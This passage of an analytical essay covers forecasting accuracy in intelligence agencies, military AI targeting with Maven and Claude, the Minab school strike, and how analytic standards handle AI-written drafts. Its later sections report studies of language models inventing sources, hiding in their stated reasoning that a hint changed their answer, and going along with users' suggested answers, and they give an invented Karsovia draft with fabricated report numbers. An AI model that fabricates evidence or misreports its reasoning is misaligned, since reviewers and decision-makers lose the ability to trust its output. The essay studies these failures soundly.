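When the analysts erred, they were usually too cautious. Events they called probable happened more often than they predicted, and events they called improbable happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of this after the fact by moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent, for example from 75 percent to 90 percent. This reduced the average gap from perfect calibration from about 13 percentage points to less than 5.

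The Canadian analysts' 94 percent success rate does not by itself show skill, because a British researcher was right 96 percent of the time by predicting that there would be no war. But the analysts also did well on forecasts that experts rated as harder, so they were probably not just predicting that nothing would change. A tougher test would compare their accuracy with that of a rule that always predicts no change.

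The study also left out forecasts that were too vague to score. About 16 percent of the unit's unconditional forecasts had no number because the analyst had used words like "could" or "might". Of those with numbers, about 20 percent had ambiguous outcomes. Mandel and Barnes checked whether these exclusions had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. Treating each forecast without a number as 50 percent raised the average score only to 0.097. However, the study provides little evidence about whether reforms work, because it has no comparison group and no scores from before 2005.

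Other national security officials seem to have the opposite problem. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and especially prone to believe false claims. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), civilian and military staff showed the same pattern, as did Americans and non-Americans. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

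The studies may disagree because they tested people under different conditions. Friedman's officials answered survey questions on their own. The Canadian analysts wrote about their specialties, consulted colleagues, and had to defend their forecasts to a manager. Correcting everyone for the same bias would be a mistake, because moving probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent made the Canadians' forecasts more accurate but would make an overconfident official's forecasts less accurate. Mandel and Tetlock think the agencies risk a similar mistake by constantly warning analysts against overconfidence and hardly ever against excessive caution.

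### Amateurs against analysts

The US agencies have also paid for large forecasting experiments. From 2011 to 2015, their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), funded five university groups to compete on questions like those analysts face, such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the groups could use any method, and the group with the best Brier scores won. The tournaments' scoring counted both the event and its opposite, which doubles the scores in the table above.

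The Good Judgment Project, which used volunteers from around the world, won by a wide margin each year. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of its participants made about 199 events over two years. Some people were consistently more accurate than others. Cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability and working in a team that shared information all predicted accuracy. The project also improved its results by grouping its best forecasters together and combining forecasts with a formula.

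These results support part of the thinking behind the reforms, because training and discussion helped. They also suggest that ICD 203 could easily be improved with finer probability categories. When researchers rounded hundreds of thousands of tournament forecasts into broad categories like the directive's, the forecasts became less accurate. Good forecasters could distinguish a 60 percent chance from a 75 percent chance, but the directive uses "likely" for both.

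The most famous claim about the tournaments is that amateurs beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified material. In 2013 David Ignatius reported in *The Washington Post* that the project's best forecasters had done about 30 percent better than those analysts. The agencies had been running a classified prediction market, in which analysts traded on the outcomes of some of the same questions. In 2015 Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared the two and found that the project's best method considerably outperformed the market.

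But the comparison mixes the skill of the forecasters with the method for combining their forecasts. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin pointed out in a 2022 review that when the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. Much of the advantage therefore seems to have come from the combining method. The analysts' trades were also a side activity, and may have been worse than the assessments they wrote for their customers.

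It is still striking that volunteers reading the news could match people with access to secrets, but they may not do so on the questions where secrets matter most. A tournament needs questions whose answers become public within months, so it could not have included the question of whether Iraq was hiding chemical weapons in 2002. The results are good evidence for averaging forecasts and scoring their accuracy, but not for replacing analysts with amateurs.

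### Iran, Kabul and Ukraine

People who discuss the reforms usually cite a few well-known judgments. One is from a National Intelligence Estimate released in December 2007, months after ODNI issued the first ICD 203. The agencies said with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003, though two years earlier they had said with high confidence that Iran was determined to build such weapons. The new judgment has held up fairly well. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that only some activities continued afterward. But the estimate defined "nuclear weapons program" in a footnote that excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, and many readers concluded that the danger had passed.

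The agencies correctly expected the Afghan government to be in serious trouble after US troops left, but they overestimated how long it would last. According to press reports, they thought in June 2021 that it could fall within six months of the withdrawal. Around August 10, officials said Kabul might fall within 90 days. The Taliban entered the city on August 15.

For months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, US agencies warned that it was coming, while several European governments doubted it. But US officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later admitted to senators that he had been wrong to doubt Ukraine's will to fight.

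Whether the reforms seem to have worked depends on which judgments one picks. Supporters can cite Iran and the warning about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while critics can cite Kabul and the forecast that Kyiv would fall. People remember these cases because they were dramatic. It is also hard to know what tradecraft contributed, since the agencies may have got the invasion right mainly because they had excellent information about Russian plans.

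We could learn very little from three cases, even if they were fairly selected. Suppose the reforms raised the share of correct judgments from 80 to 90 percent. The chance of getting all three right would rise from 51 to 73 percent, so a perfect record would be unsurprising with or without the reforms. With 300 judgments, the agencies would expect 270 correct answers instead of 240, a difference much too large to explain by chance.

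The Afghanistan and Ukraine forecasts suggest that the agencies' bias can run in either direction. They overrated the Afghan army's willingness to fight, and six months later they underrated the Ukrainian army's. A general warning against optimism would have helped with Afghanistan but made the Ukraine forecast worse.

### What the agencies check

By 2020, evaluators had spent more than a decade scoring hundreds of the agencies' papers, according to CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), a report on a conference that ODNI sponsored. RAND found that the agencies' evaluation programs did not try to assess whether the analysis was accurate. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the early reforms, said the data showed that "in aggregate, we're getting better", which may well be true of the quality of the writing and sourcing. But scores can also rise because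 analysts learn what reviewers look for, and some participants at the conference voiced fears that the standards had become a box-checking exercise.

After Iraq, the United States completed three of the four steps of learning. Inquiries noticed the errors and explained them, and the agencies changed their rules, training and reviews. On the public evidence, the agencies have not taken the fourth step of checking whether the changes made their judgments more accurate. They have mostly checked whether analysts follow the new rules.

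Australia's Office of National Intelligence comes closer to checking accuracy. Its analysts regularly review whether the main judgments in the previous year's papers still hold, and defend their answers to a senior manager and a team of tradecraft specialists. The process is slow and takes time away from new work. It may also reward vague judgments, because each branch assesses its own papers first and vague judgments are easier to defend.

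ODNI could run a better test by taking papers that its reviewers scored several years ago and asking people who have not seen the scores to list the forecasts in them and record what happened. If high-scoring papers turned out no more accurate than low-scoring ones, the standards would need to change. This would not be very expensive, since two experts in the Canadian study recorded the outcomes of nearly 2,000 forecasts.

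## Where is AI used in classified work, and what has gone wrong?

American agencies are adding AI to their classified work without having published how accurate that work was before. The CIA has used AI to write an intelligence report for the first time, and it plans to give its analysts AI "co-workers". In December 2025, the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a site where military and civilian staff can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. In May 2026, the department reached agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. These networks are separate from the public internet, so developers see much less of how their models are used there than they do with ordinary customers.

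Outsiders know most about AI in targeting, because missiles leave evidence that satellites and reporters can photograph.

### How Maven speeds up targeting

The main targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in March 2026 that it also identifies the American unit best placed to strike a target and suggests an angle of attack and a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging on a screen, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

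The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as would have been possible without it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. After a month the total had reached 13,000, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

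The American version of Maven ran partly on Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Press reports differ on what Claude did. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites sources who said that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and issued coordinates, and that pairing it with Claude sped up the campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude itself suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and helps intelligence officers identify points of interest.

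Some of this disagreement may come from loose use of "suggest". The United States had been preparing target lists for a war with Iran for decades, so software could "suggest" a building by finding it in an old record and moving it up the list. People have to approve whatever the software suggests. Staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and usually a three-star commander signs off.

### Why the Pentagon chose speed

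Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026, shortly before the war. He told the department to accept imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not always do what its developers and operators intend, because he thought moving too slowly was the greater risk. He described military AI as a race that whoever adopted and learned fastest would win. He therefore wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, with contracts that allowed any lawful use.

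Delay can get people killed, for example if slow planning gives an enemy time to launch its missiles. But commanders can weigh that risk against the risk of faulty AI only if they know how often the AI fails. Learning quickly also requires finding mistakes quickly and telling the people who might repeat them.

The war has not shown that speed was decisive either. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, had reportedly told Washington that he had mostly run out of targets, but Iran was still attacking US forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

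### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that AI could make surveillance far more intrusive than existing law anticipated.

The Pentagon replied that it should be free to use a product it had bought for any lawful purpose. A serious argument for this is that voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but have no say over a company's terms of service, and that an officer in the middle of an operation can't stop to negotiate with a supplier. The administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and began replacing Claude with rival models.

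Anthropic sued on March 9, 2026. Its lawyers pointed out that the military had reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran within hours of the measures against the company. This suggests the Pentagon did not think the software itself was dangerous. It may have worried more about depending on a company that could refuse to cooperate, and heavy use of Claude in wartime would make that worry more understandable.

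Anthropic's limits would probably not have prevented the worst known error of the war. By CENTCOM's account, people made every final decision on what to strike, so neither limit applied.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while classes were in session. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard navy base that US forces were attacking.

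Abdollah Karyanipak had come to collect his sons, aged 7 and 8. He told The Washington Post that he heard a missile hit, then two more blasts five or ten seconds later. Both boys died. A local media organization with government ties was present when he spoke, but the newspaper also verified a video of the aftermath.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, describes a longer interval between strikes. In this account, the principal moved the children into a prayer room after the first strike and called their parents, and the second strike hit that room. The interval matters because nobody could have reconsidered the attack in ten seconds, but someone might have been able to stop it if several minutes passed. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school.

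The number of dead is also uncertain. Early figures came from Iranian state media, and American politicians were still repeating them in the summer, for instance in a July letter to Hegseth and Cooper (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays other figures from a Bloomberg investigation, and *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count.

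| Source | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in The Washington Post, March | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July | 182 | 168 |
| Senators' letter, July | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Minab prosecutor, final count | 156 | 120 |

The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, with 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the 120 pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school. The monitoring group Airwars, which recorded the names and ages of the dead from public information, also found that the strike killed more than 100 schoolchildren (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).

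### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up separating it from the base, the nearby watchtowers came down, and the school gained three public entrances. A satellite picture from 2018 shows a soccer pitch, playground markings and brightly painted walls. The school had also been visible online for years.

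The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the main American database of possible targets. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its record current. The Minab record still described the school building as a military target. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for that record was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's own intelligence staff.

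One analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database, according to The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*. The note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody corrected the record.

The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

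Old pictures may not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the playground had been visible from space for at least a year. If both reports are right, the military's outdated pictures may have shown a school. A new photograph would have helped only if someone had examined it for signs of civilian use, because someone who expects to see part of a naval base can easily overlook a playground.

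### The warnings

The people approving the strikes had some reason to doubt the records. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in key databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that there were repeated warnings to verify the information again, but analysts could not update all of it before the attack.

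As CNN describes them, these warnings were about the age of the data and did not identify this particular building as a school. They applied to a large share of the list, so they gave commanders little help in choosing which record to check first. That makes the decision easier to understand but does not excuse it, because the commanders could have held back the sites with old records, or at least those in towns, until someone had looked at a current picture.

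US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has said publicly whether CENTCOM carried it out.

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Just Security argues that the United States probably broke this duty, because the school was a fixed building and was recognizable in commercial satellite images. But a war crime generally requires intent, and the analysis found no sign that anyone in the chain knew the building was a school. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime, and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence".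 The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

### What investigators found, and what officials have admitted

The Pentagon has not published its findings, so everything known about them comes from people who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously.

By March 11, a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that the United States was responsible for the strike. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. The investigators had considered whether AI or other software was at fault, but officials said this was unlikely and described the strike as a common human error.

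In September, officials involved in the internal review gave Bloomberg a longer list of causes, including outdated intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90 percent, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. No one on that staff reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon "blames AI", mentions only one of these causes.

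The March and September accounts can both be true, because the first is about who made the mistake and the second is also about why nobody caught it. But outsiders cannot tell what "overreliance" means here without seeing the report. The investigators may have found that an officer accepted false information from Maven, or only that the staff had too little time because the software let them plan so many strikes.

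Officials have said far less on the record. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. In June he said "Mistakes are made; war is nasty", and in July he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. Hegseth said in March that the strike was under investigation and that the United States never targets civilians. Four months after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

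Reporters established some facts without these sources. Munitions experts identified a Tomahawk in a video of the attack on the neighboring base, and newspapers used satellite images to trace the school's separation from the base. Other claims depend on one or two anonymous people. For instance, one source told The Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby. Neither claim fully matches later accounts of an outdated naval record.

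### The inquiry so far

The military noticed its error quickly. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg, and within a week analysts had finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment.

The third stage is a deeper review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence, usually by the DIA, and is the closest thing in this process to an intelligence post-mortem. As of early July, nobody had ordered this review. A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace it. Another of CNN's sources said the two could have run at the same time.

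The same source also suspected a political motive. In 2025 the DIA did the same kind of review of US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and its findings contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The White House and Hegseth were furious, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. This one person's suspicion is hard to verify, but a manager who remembered what happened to Kruse would have had little incentive to order another frank review.

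The general submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. An official said the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed more study. Meanwhile, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the service members involved had told investigators, even though commanders were still bombing Iran and could have used that information to avoid the same mistake.

Congress has had little success getting the report. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he handed it over, according to Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The same month, an NBC News story, reposted as Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*, reported that the Pentagon might classify it. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 midterms, although it had been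 nearly finished for months. On November 26, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it.

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The company said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault. The new features could be useful, but outsiders can't tell whether they would have caught the Minab error.

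### Could AI have mattered if the data was wrong?

There is a good case that AI was incidental to the school strike. The mistaken record was years old, the analyst's note was in the wrong system, and people were responsible for checking both. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who make this argument. A former senior defense official also told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

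The military has made a very similar mistake without modern AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA had used outdated maps, and military planners assumed it had verified the site.

Even so, fast software could have contributed to the Minab strike in several ways. One is by increasing the number of targets. Suppose, for illustration, that one record in 1,000 wrongly describes a civilian building as military. A force that strikes 100 targets in a day has about a 10 percent chance of hitting at least one such building. If it strikes 1,000 using equally accurate records, the chance is about 63 percent. Commanders can offset this by checking ten times as many records, but that takes time. People familiar with the vetting process said older targets may not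 have received an updated check because of the operation's speed and scale.

Just Security suggests that Maven may also have "laundered" the outdated label, making an old record look more reliable than it was. An officer who sees exact coordinates and a high priority on a modern screen may assume that someone has recently confirmed what the building is. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make this worse.

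Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab. Palantir says that identifying such problems was not its job. If those reports are accurate, this failure resembles earlier ones in which people assumed that checking the intelligence was someone else's job. The DIA passed on Curveball's stories about Iraqi germ weapons because it thought the analysts were responsible for vetting them, and the planners in 1999 thought vetting was the CIA's job.

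Software could also have prevented the strike. A program that checked the coordinates against a public map might have detected a school there and sent the target back to a person. Some targeting experts want more AI for this reason. Larry Lewis, who has advised the government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

On the public evidence, outdated data was the main cause. No published evidence shows that an AI system independently selected the school, and none rules out that Maven recommended it from the old record. To settle this, investigators would need to know whether the site would have been on a list of 100 targets prepared by hand, and what Maven displayed about the age of the record. The neighboring base was an obvious target because Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, so the school might well have been hit in a slower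 campaign too.

There is also no public sign that misaligned AI was involved at Minab. If Maven passed on an outdated label, it was doing the task its operators had given it, but with bad information.

### Nobody outside knows the error rate

The Pentagon has published almost nothing about how often its AI makes mistakes in classified use. Department data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather, according to Military Times. The figures are old, and the system has changed a lot since then. They measure how well the software recognized objects in images and can't be read as an error rate for strikes, because people review targets and many targets come from other sources.

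Calculating an error rate requires counting both the mistakes and the occasions when a mistake was possible. The public has a rough total of targets struck in the Iran war, but does not know how many of them AI suggested, how many AI suggestions officers rejected, or how many strikes hit something that didn't match its description in the record.

Dividing one school by 13,000 targets therefore wouldn't give a meaningful error rate. The public learned about Minab because the missile hit a school full of children in a town, and video soon appeared online. If another missile destroyed an empty warehouse that the database listed as an arms depot, nobody outside the military might find out. Mistakes in written intelligence are even harder to detect from outside, because a false sentence in a secret paper leaves no visible damage.

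The number of known AI errors depends on how an error is defined. Minab may qualify if the definition includes any harm to which AI contributed, but may not if it includes only false outputs from a model.

Members of Congress may not know much more. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress lacked the detail to tell whether a person always approves strikes. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he told NOTUS (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*). More than 120 House Democrats, however, asked Hegseth what role AI had played in choosing targets.

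With so little data, critics cannot show that AI has made American strikes or intelligence less accurate, and the Pentagon has not shown the public that AI has made them more accurate. The lack of known failures in other classified systems is weak evidence that those systems work, because outsiders would probably not hear about a failure. It is also not evidence of hidden failures. Team B made that kind of mistake when it treated the lack of a known Soviet submarine detector as a sign that the Soviets had hidden one.

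## Can the analytic standards catch errors in AI-written analysis?

Outsiders rarely see a classified paper, so the agency's own reviewers have to catch its errors. Their main tool is ICD 203, a set of nine tradecraft standards that ODNI wrote with human analysts in mind. The standards work well against a badly argued AI draft but are much weaker against one that is well argued and false, because reviewers apply them to the text, and a language model can present false claims in the form the standards require.

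### One draft, nine standards

Suppose an analyst asks a language model about Karsovia, an invented country, and gets this paragraph:

> Reporting indicates that Karsovia could soon base anti-ship missiles at the port of Selm. The navy has ordered launch pads for the site, and recent construction there confirms the plan. This would be a significant escalation.

| Standard | What a reviewer can see in the text | What the reviewer would have to look up |
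|---|---|---|
| Sources | "Reporting" names no source | Whether the reports exist, and whether they are independent |
| Uncertainty | "Could soon" gives no probability, date or confidence level | Whether the evidence supports any particular number |
| Assumptions | The draft assumes the construction is for missiles | Which details came from a report and which the model added |
| Alternatives | There are none | Whether another explanation fits the evidence better |
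| Relevance | "Escalation" tells the customer nothing about what is at risk | What the customer needs to decide |
| Argument | "Confirms" is too strong for some building work | Whether the model left out contrary reports |
| Change | There is no comparison with earlier judgments | What the agency said last time |
| Accuracy | The claim is too vague to be proved wrong | What Karsovia does next |
| Visuals | A map would help | Whether any picture shows what its caption says |

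The faults in the middle column are easy to see, and a model can easily fix them. If the analyst pastes in the nine standards and asks for another try, the result might be:

> Karsovia will likely base anti-ship missiles at Selm by June, which would put our supply route to the islands within range. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. Three sources with direct access report that the navy has ordered launch pads (reports 114, 127 and 131), and satellite photographs from February show fresh concrete. We assume the concrete is for the pads. It could instead be for a fish-processing plant, but this is unlikely because the site has a military fence. We would change our view if refrigeration equipment arrived. In October we judged this move unlikely, but we changed our judgment because of the new reports.

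Suppose reports 114 and 127 came from the same man, report 131 does not exist, and no photograph shows a fence. A reviewer who had only this paragraph would still find little to criticize. The model rewrote the draft without new evidence, adding the kind of detail that a good paper contains.

Human analysts can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. The Iraq estimate attributed Curveball's claims to multiple sources. But an analyst who writes "three sources" has usually opened three reports, and a reviewer can't assume that a model has done the same.

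In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst writing at Harvard, works out what an AI tool would need to meet the standards on assumptions and alternatives. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy who ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should quote those facts and keep them separate from the conclusion that he was trying to lose the people following him. If it says only that he "drove evasively", the reader can't tell what the watchers saw. If a later report establishes that somebody else was driving, the tool has to revise everything it built on the first report.

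It is an open question whether anyone can verify that a model follows the analytic standards. An Air Force intelligence unit poses it as a research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. One difficulty the unit mentions is that the same input can produce different outputs, so a reviewer who repeats the analyst's question may not get the paragraph she is checking.

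### Sources that do not exist

Invented sources are the best-measured problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten AI systems had cited in answers to research questions. It counted an address as invented if it failed to open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The table covers six of the ten systems.

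| System | Addresses cited | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o, with search | 387 | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search | 1,609 | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with search | 1,735 | 3.2% |

These figures are approximate because the archive misses some real pages, and the companies have since released newer models. "Deep research" systems run many searches and write a long report, so their output is closest to an analyst's paper. The two in the study cited far more sources than the others, but one had the worst rate of the ten systems and the other had one of the lowest, so a long list of citations doesn't show that a report was prepared carefully.

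Even a low rate of invented citations matters in a long paper. If 5 percent are invented, and the errors are independent, a paper with 20 citations has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one invented citation.

Older models were much worse. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of invented references, describes an early test in which Walters and Wilder asked two models for short literature reviews. GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 invented 18 percent, often by attaching a real author's name to a made-up title. Those were academic references rather than web addresses, so the rates are not directly comparable with the newer ones.

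Software can catch most of these errors. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests web addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the same program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

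An agency could do the same by looking up report numbers in its own database, but a program without access to a compartment couldn't tell an invented report from a real one in that compartment. The lookup would also show only that report 114 exists. Someone would still have to read it to find out whether it mentions launch pads and whether it came from the same man as report 127.

### Does the model's working show how it reached its answer?

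A reviewer who can't judge the evidence from the text might ask to see the model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agency can save it, but it helps only if it reflects what produced the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 models with public weights acknowledge in their reasoning that a hint changed their answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, the share of cases in which the model acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In an earlier study that Young extended, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

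A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. An agency that saves only the finished draft would lose most of these acknowledgments.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look again at an option and find a sound reason for choosing it. The results also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

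Reviewers can avoid part of this dispute by copying the experiment instead of reading the model's explanation. They could ask the model the Karsovia question several times in neutral words, and several times with a suggested answer. If the conclusion changes to match the suggestion, they know the suggestion influenced it, whatever reasoning the model gives.

### Agreement with the analyst

In ordinary work, analysts' questions often suggest an answer. An analyst who types "Why is Karsovia moving missiles to Selm?" has already told the model that the missiles are moving. In 2002, the CIA's weapons center similarly sent its collectors a list of questions that assumed Iraq's programs existed.

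Language models tend to go along with such cues. Young cites an earlier study in which five leading assistants consistently shifted toward answers their users suggested. In Young's own experiment, models that followed this kind of hint acknowledged it 53.9 percent of the time. That figure deserves little weight because the classification methods barely agreed on these cases. It also measures only how often models acknowledged the hint after following it, not how often they followed it.

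A reviewer could not see any of this in the finished paragraph. They need the analyst's prompt, and preferably the whole conversation, because an analyst may reveal her opinion several questions before she asks for a draft.

### Is "likely" really likely?

The second Karsovia draft follows the directive by using "likely", which the directive defines as 55 to 80 percent. But the paragraph can't show whether events the model calls likely happen that often. Young cites research in which language models could predict fairly well whether they would answer a question correctly. Exam questions have known answers, though, and a model that can predict when it will get a chemistry question wrong may still be poor at judging a foreign navy's plans.

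A test closer to intelligence work gave discouraging results. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) follows the steps of real research into cyberattacks, and analysts judge the results on criteria that include whether the stated confidence is appropriate. According to the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), the models were adequate at sorting 488 articles by relevance, but analysts found none acceptable at drafting reports that required working out who was behind a complex attack. The test came from a single organization. It included models of GPT-4's generation, so current models may do better.

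An agency could measure calibration directly by recording a model's probabilities and computing Brier scores, as the Canadian researchers did for human analysts. A model can easily answer thousands of questions, which solves the problem of small samples. But the questions have to concern events that haven't happened yet. If the agency uses old ones, the outcomes may be in the model's training data, which would make the model look like a better forecaster than it is.

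### The person who approves the draft

Agencies rely on a human analyst to catch what the standards miss. McMahon cites two experiments that give reason to doubt this will work. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4 for a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. In the other experiment, which Dell'Acqua ran alone, recruiters with a good AI tool judged job applications less accurately than recruiters with a worse one, apparently because they put in less effort. A more reliable model could therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

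Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI. People who knew a little about AI were especially likely to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Trained analysts may be more skeptical than the public, but they also work to deadlines and may use the same tool every day.

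In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal in June 2026, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that the problem starts before there is a draft to approve. A model that suggests how to frame a question and which explanations to consider has influenced the analyst's judgment before she checks its work. She may reject every sentence about launch pads and never ask whether the navy is leaving Selm. Pfaff also worries that models will steer analysts toward mainstream interpretations, and that junior analysts will learn less if they argue less with their mentors.

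Her essay gives reasons to expect these effects but doesn't measure them. It also claims that AI cannot think, based partly on language models' answers when asked. Those answers are poor evidence, since a model's description of itself can be wrong. Her argument doesn't need the claim, because an analyst can also be misled by a colleague who can think.

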